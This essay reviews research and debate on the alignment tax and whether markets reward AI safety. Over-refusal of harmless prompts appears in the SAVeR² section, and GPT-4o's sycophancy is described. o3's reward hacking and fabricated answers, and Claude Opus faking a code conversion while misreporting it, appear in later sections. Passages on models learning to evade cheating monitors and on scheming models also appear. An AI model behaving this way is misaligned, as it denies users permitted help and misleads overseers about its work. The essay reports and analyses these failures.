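Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training damaged reasoning because the training text was unlike the model's own. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal had reduced its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rephrased examples, the score was 48.7%, which still left a tax of about nine points. The average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training.

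Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, restricted how training could change the model by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction with far fewer parameters. The models became about as safe as fully retrained ones, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models. A 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved across the tests. The method was not effective on models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

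Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained for safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculated two directions in which to adjust the model, *g*ₛ for safety and *g*ᵣ for reasoning, and replaced the safety direction with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If the directions do not conflict, the product in the numerator is zero or positive and the formula leaves the safety adjustment unchanged. If they conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety adjustment that would undo reasoning. For example, if *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and *g*ₛ = (−3, 4), the safety adjustment becomes (0, 4).

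The alignment tax almost disappeared on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score went from 65.5% to 64.8% and a 14-billion one's from 73.4% to 73.8%, while both became much safer. But the smaller model now refused 47.7% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, up from 4.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3%, and average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Sun and colleagues therefore still faced a trade-off, now between safety and helpfulness rather than safety and reasoning.

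This is a good reason to follow the advice of *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) offers a theory of why the loss varies. It treats safety and capability as directions in a model's internal representations. If the two directions are at right angles, training can increase safety without changing capability.

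All these experiments concern shallow alignment, mostly the refusal of harmful requests. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, and suggested that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. Refusal may therefore be unusually easy to teach, and a falling alignment tax on refusal is weak evidence about the tax on robust alignment.

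### Anthropic's six-week delay

Safety work can also delay a developer's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

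Six weeks probably overstates how much capability Anthropic gave up, since its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Some of the delay was for security against theft, which is not part of the alignment tax.

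Too little safety can also slow a developer down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach in July had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More work on containment beforehand might have saved more time than it took, like the first four units of testing in the invented example. Amodei, by contrast, presented Anthropic's delay as giving up part of its lead, which would make it like the later units that a developer interested only in capability would skip.

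## Do markets reward robust safety or only helpfulness?

Anthropic could delay its next model only by giving up part of its lead. If customers paid more for a safer model, safety work of that kind would pay for itself and no developer would have to sacrifice anything. The third objection is that customers do not pay for it:

1. Buyers choose a model by what they notice when they use it, such as correct answers, speed and a pleasant manner.
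2. Developers measure what buyers notice and train for it.
3. Some safety matters only in rare situations, or in situations that have not arisen yet, so a buyer comparing two models cannot tell which has more of it.
4. A developer therefore earns nothing by providing that safety, and falls behind if it costs time or performance.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly complained that researchers across the field were mostly solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

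The argument is weaker for rare failures than for future ones. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has only about a 10% chance of encountering sabotage that year. But if all its customers together give it a billion tasks, it will sabotage about 100,000 of them, and the developer has a good commercial reason to find these cases before a journalist does. Commercial pressure can push developers to fix a rare failure as long as somebody recognises it, but not a failure that looks like success or one that will occur only when a system is powerful enough to get away with it, because nobody complains about either.

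### Davidad's case that misaligned products don't sell

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government research programme on AI safety, thinks the market is already pushing developers towards alignment. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from above 70% in 2022.

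Davidad starts from experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, and that training on any kind of conduct shifts a model's behavior in general toward one end. In his view, if a sophisticated judge rewards the model for virtue, as in constitutional training, the model gets better all round. If an automatic test rewards it for getting a result, some of the successes will come from deception, and training will make deception more common. He calls o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, a pathological liar, and blames too much training of the second kind. Customers dislike such models, he argues, so developers have an economic reason to limit the training that produces them. AE Studio made a related argument in 2025 when it compared alignment to clean energy, which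 can win customers on cost as well as on principle.

Davidad's argument depends on honesty in everyday work and restraint in unprecedented situations coming from the same disposition. If they do, customers who insist on honesty will also get restraint. He makes an exception for a "sharp left turn", in which capability jumps suddenly and alignment fails to keep up, calling it "a completely different story". That is close to the case that worries Yudkowsky, so the two disagree more about whether such a jump will happen than about markets.

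The host, Nathan Labenz, doubted that misaligned products fail to sell. He suggested that in two years a model might do three months' work from a single prompt, with a one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 chance of actively working against its user. Davidad agreed that this was a fair reading of the trend and proposed using teams of AIs. If each of 20 AIs had a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority would never defect together. He is right if the AIs fail independently, since the chance of 11 or more defecting on the same day is then about 2 in 10²⁸. But the same situation could lead all 20 copies of one model to defect. Davidad thinks different standing instructions would probably make the copies different enough, though he gave no figures.

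### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered davidad a month later in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the same podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He agreed that constitutional training is the more hopeful approach, and that Anthropic has done well partly because customers want reliable models. But he thinks customers want capability more, and will tolerate a good deal of misbehaviour from the most capable model as long as they can manage it. He expects that most people would use the model that broke into Hugging Face if OpenAI sold it with added guardrails and it were much better than the alternatives.

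He also distrusts any plan that relies on every developer adopting the better technique. He said Anthropic and OpenAI both still do enough reinforcement learning to cause problems, whatever customers might prefer. He proposes holding developers strictly liable for any act by their AI that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. That would give developers a reason to prevent harms that buyers never see, but in the worst accidents it has the same weakness that Byrnes found in liability insurance.

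Mowshowitz draws his evidence that customers tolerate misalignment from two OpenAI models of spring 2025, GPT-4o and o3. Both are now old, but their faults are unusually well documented.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

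Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

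So far, these events fit the mechanism the critics describe. Buyers rewarded what pleased them, the developer trained for it, and the people who noticed something wrong had no metric to weigh against users' ratings. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress and that they had not directly blocked launches, which it promised to change.

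But OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, had seen from early use and feedback by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Mowshowitz said that the sycophantic model remained the world's default for months and that a vocal group still demands its return, but he was speaking of GPT-4o in general. The version OpenAI condemned lasted only a few days. The campaign to bring GPT-4o back shows that some people grow attached to a model that experts think is bad for them. It does not show how many, because people who post angry replies to Sam Altman are not a representative sample of customers.

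### What o3 got wrong

o3 is a stronger case for Mowshowitz, because OpenAI published some of the model's faults on the day it released it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares o3 with its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47%, but its rate of made-up answers rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false.

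*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 also cheated on programming and AI research tasks. On one set of tasks, HCAST, it engaged in reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was meant to measure) in 0.7% of runs. On another, RE-Bench, the rate was about 30%, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that.

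The model understood what people wanted. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat barely changed how often it cheated.

Mowshowitz says that people used o3 anyway because it reasoned better than any other available model. He offers no sales figures, and he concedes that its lying made him and others leave it sooner than they otherwise would have. Davidad draws the opposite lesson from o3, that the industry saw the problem and learned from it. Both can be right, because customers put up with a visible fault for some months and then left when they had an equally capable alternative. That delay did little damage with o3, but it would matter much more with a system that could do irreversible harm in the meantime.

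A fault can persist even when developers have a reason to fix it. METR pointed out that reward hacking hurts users and therefore profits, and took its appearance in models from several developers as a sign that it may be hard to remove.

### How RLHF helped to start a race

A method that customers love can also do harm by bringing dangerous systems closer. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that RLHF did this. His history covers what researchers there did in the name of alignment.

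At OpenAI, people worried about AI risk developed RLHF for language models as a step towards overseeing systems more capable than themselves. By 2021 John Schulman, one of the company's early researchers, was working on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. His safety argument was that models able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas from InstructGPT, and one member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Similarly, DeepMind's work on an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow was presented as alignment research and became important for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

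ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and many billions of dollars of investment in AI followed. Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that nobody should assume that work called alignment research is good for the world.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, had already defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He says he always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people struggle to judge the consequences of a model's actions and a deceptive model might turn on them before they could correct it. He thought researchers would make little progress on those problems until somebody had built the basic method and seen it fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use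 many of the same techniques.

He argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because it added little to profits at the time, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed more of that effect to the free, simple chat window and to the public not knowing how good language models had already become.

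The closest thing to a test compares two OpenAI models from 2022. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. One reader who had used the earlier model for small Turing tests found ChatGPT far better at conversation. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data, which would confound the comparison. Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT raters' preference for a small model with RLHF over a much larger one without it. A colleague warned him, though, that OpenAI had trained the small model to please those raters.

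Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka still thought each dollar of this money would speed up AI several times as much as the average dollar, and that ChatGPT might have made the AI race much fiercer. All of these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer.

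Another reader presented Christiano with a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers contributed nothing by doing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers are responsible for speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and differently, can be valuable in itself. The dilemma remains awkward for AE Studio's strategy of relying on developers' self-interest. The more profitable a method is, the sooner companies would have found it without help, and the more it speeds up AI if safety researchers find it first. Accepting that acceleration is worthwhile only if the method also works on dangerous systems, and Christiano never claimed that simple RLHF does.

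### Seeming useful and being useful

By 2026 customers were giving whole projects to AI models, which made it harder to judge the quality of the work they got back. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, argues that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check.

The essay draws mainly on one researcher's use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different design, it added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they covered had changed, and the model described its work as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked directly, it admitted that it had not done the conversion. On some very hard tasks, Opus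 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

These are one person's impressions, and he says in the essay that his tasks were unusually difficult and that people doing ordinary programming would see fewer problems. But his explanation is a version of the commercial objection. He suspects that training rewarded whatever convinced the grader, which is not always good work when tasks are hard to check. Customers could also mistake convincing work for good work on such tasks.

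Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to reduce the problems it describes. It gives a 70% chance that within a year they will have shrunk greatly on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will have almost disappeared. It cares more about how companies achieve this than whether they do. If companies collect better training data for profitable tasks that are fairly easy to check, safety research may gain very little. If they find general methods that make a model try hard at everything, safety research would benefit too, provided the model is not scheming against the companies. The research Redwood most wants done, such as working out how to align a vastly superhuman system, is conceptually confusing and hard even for experts to judge, and companies have little commercial reason to make models good at it.

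It also describes how the market could make things worse. Training often rewards cheating, and companies then choose the training methods whose models behave best with customers. This favours models that cheat in training and behave well afterwards. A scheming model would do both, since cheating in training protects its aims and behaving well afterwards avoids suspicion.

### What a low cheating rate shows

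Buyers could reward safety more accurately if they had good measurements of it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the benchmarks of the time provided any. They gave dozens of models a range of ability tests and combined the results into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between them. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark:

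$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists, *ρ* is 1. If the top two swap places on one list, *ρ* is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of moral judgment and of truthful answers to misleading questions, correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore advertise an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks did not correlate as closely, and more capable models did worse on a test that counts dangerous knowledge against them. An optimist can reply that some kinds of safety do improve with capability. But where the correlation is weak or negative, someone has to work on safety separately, and markets would reward that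 work only if buyers valued the result.

Tests of how models behave as agents, such as METR's, come closer to measuring what critics care about. They can show what a model does when it could gain by cheating, not only whether it knows the right answer.

If a leading model seldom cheated in such tests, that would support the optimists somewhat by suggesting that a model can be capable without cheating. It would be weaker evidence that customers caused the good behavior, since technical skill or the developer's own concern about safety could also explain it.

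An average also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. davidad and Mowshowitz both remember o3 as a liar, but it would have looked trustworthy on HCAST alone, where it cheated less than 1% of the time. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated constantly.

A test also cannot count cheating that nobody detects. METR once searched the same set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The score inspection found three cases of cheating and the transcript reader found four. Two cases were common to both, so together they found five. If the two methods missed cases independently, the best estimate of the true total would be 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. But cheating that looked like honest work would escape both methods and would not affect the estimate.

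A company that wants to publish a low cheating rate could punish a model in training each time a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which strong training pressure had that result. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the loophole and then close it in the scoring program, so that the model has less to gain by cheating. A customer comparing two equally low rates could not tell which approach each developer had taken.
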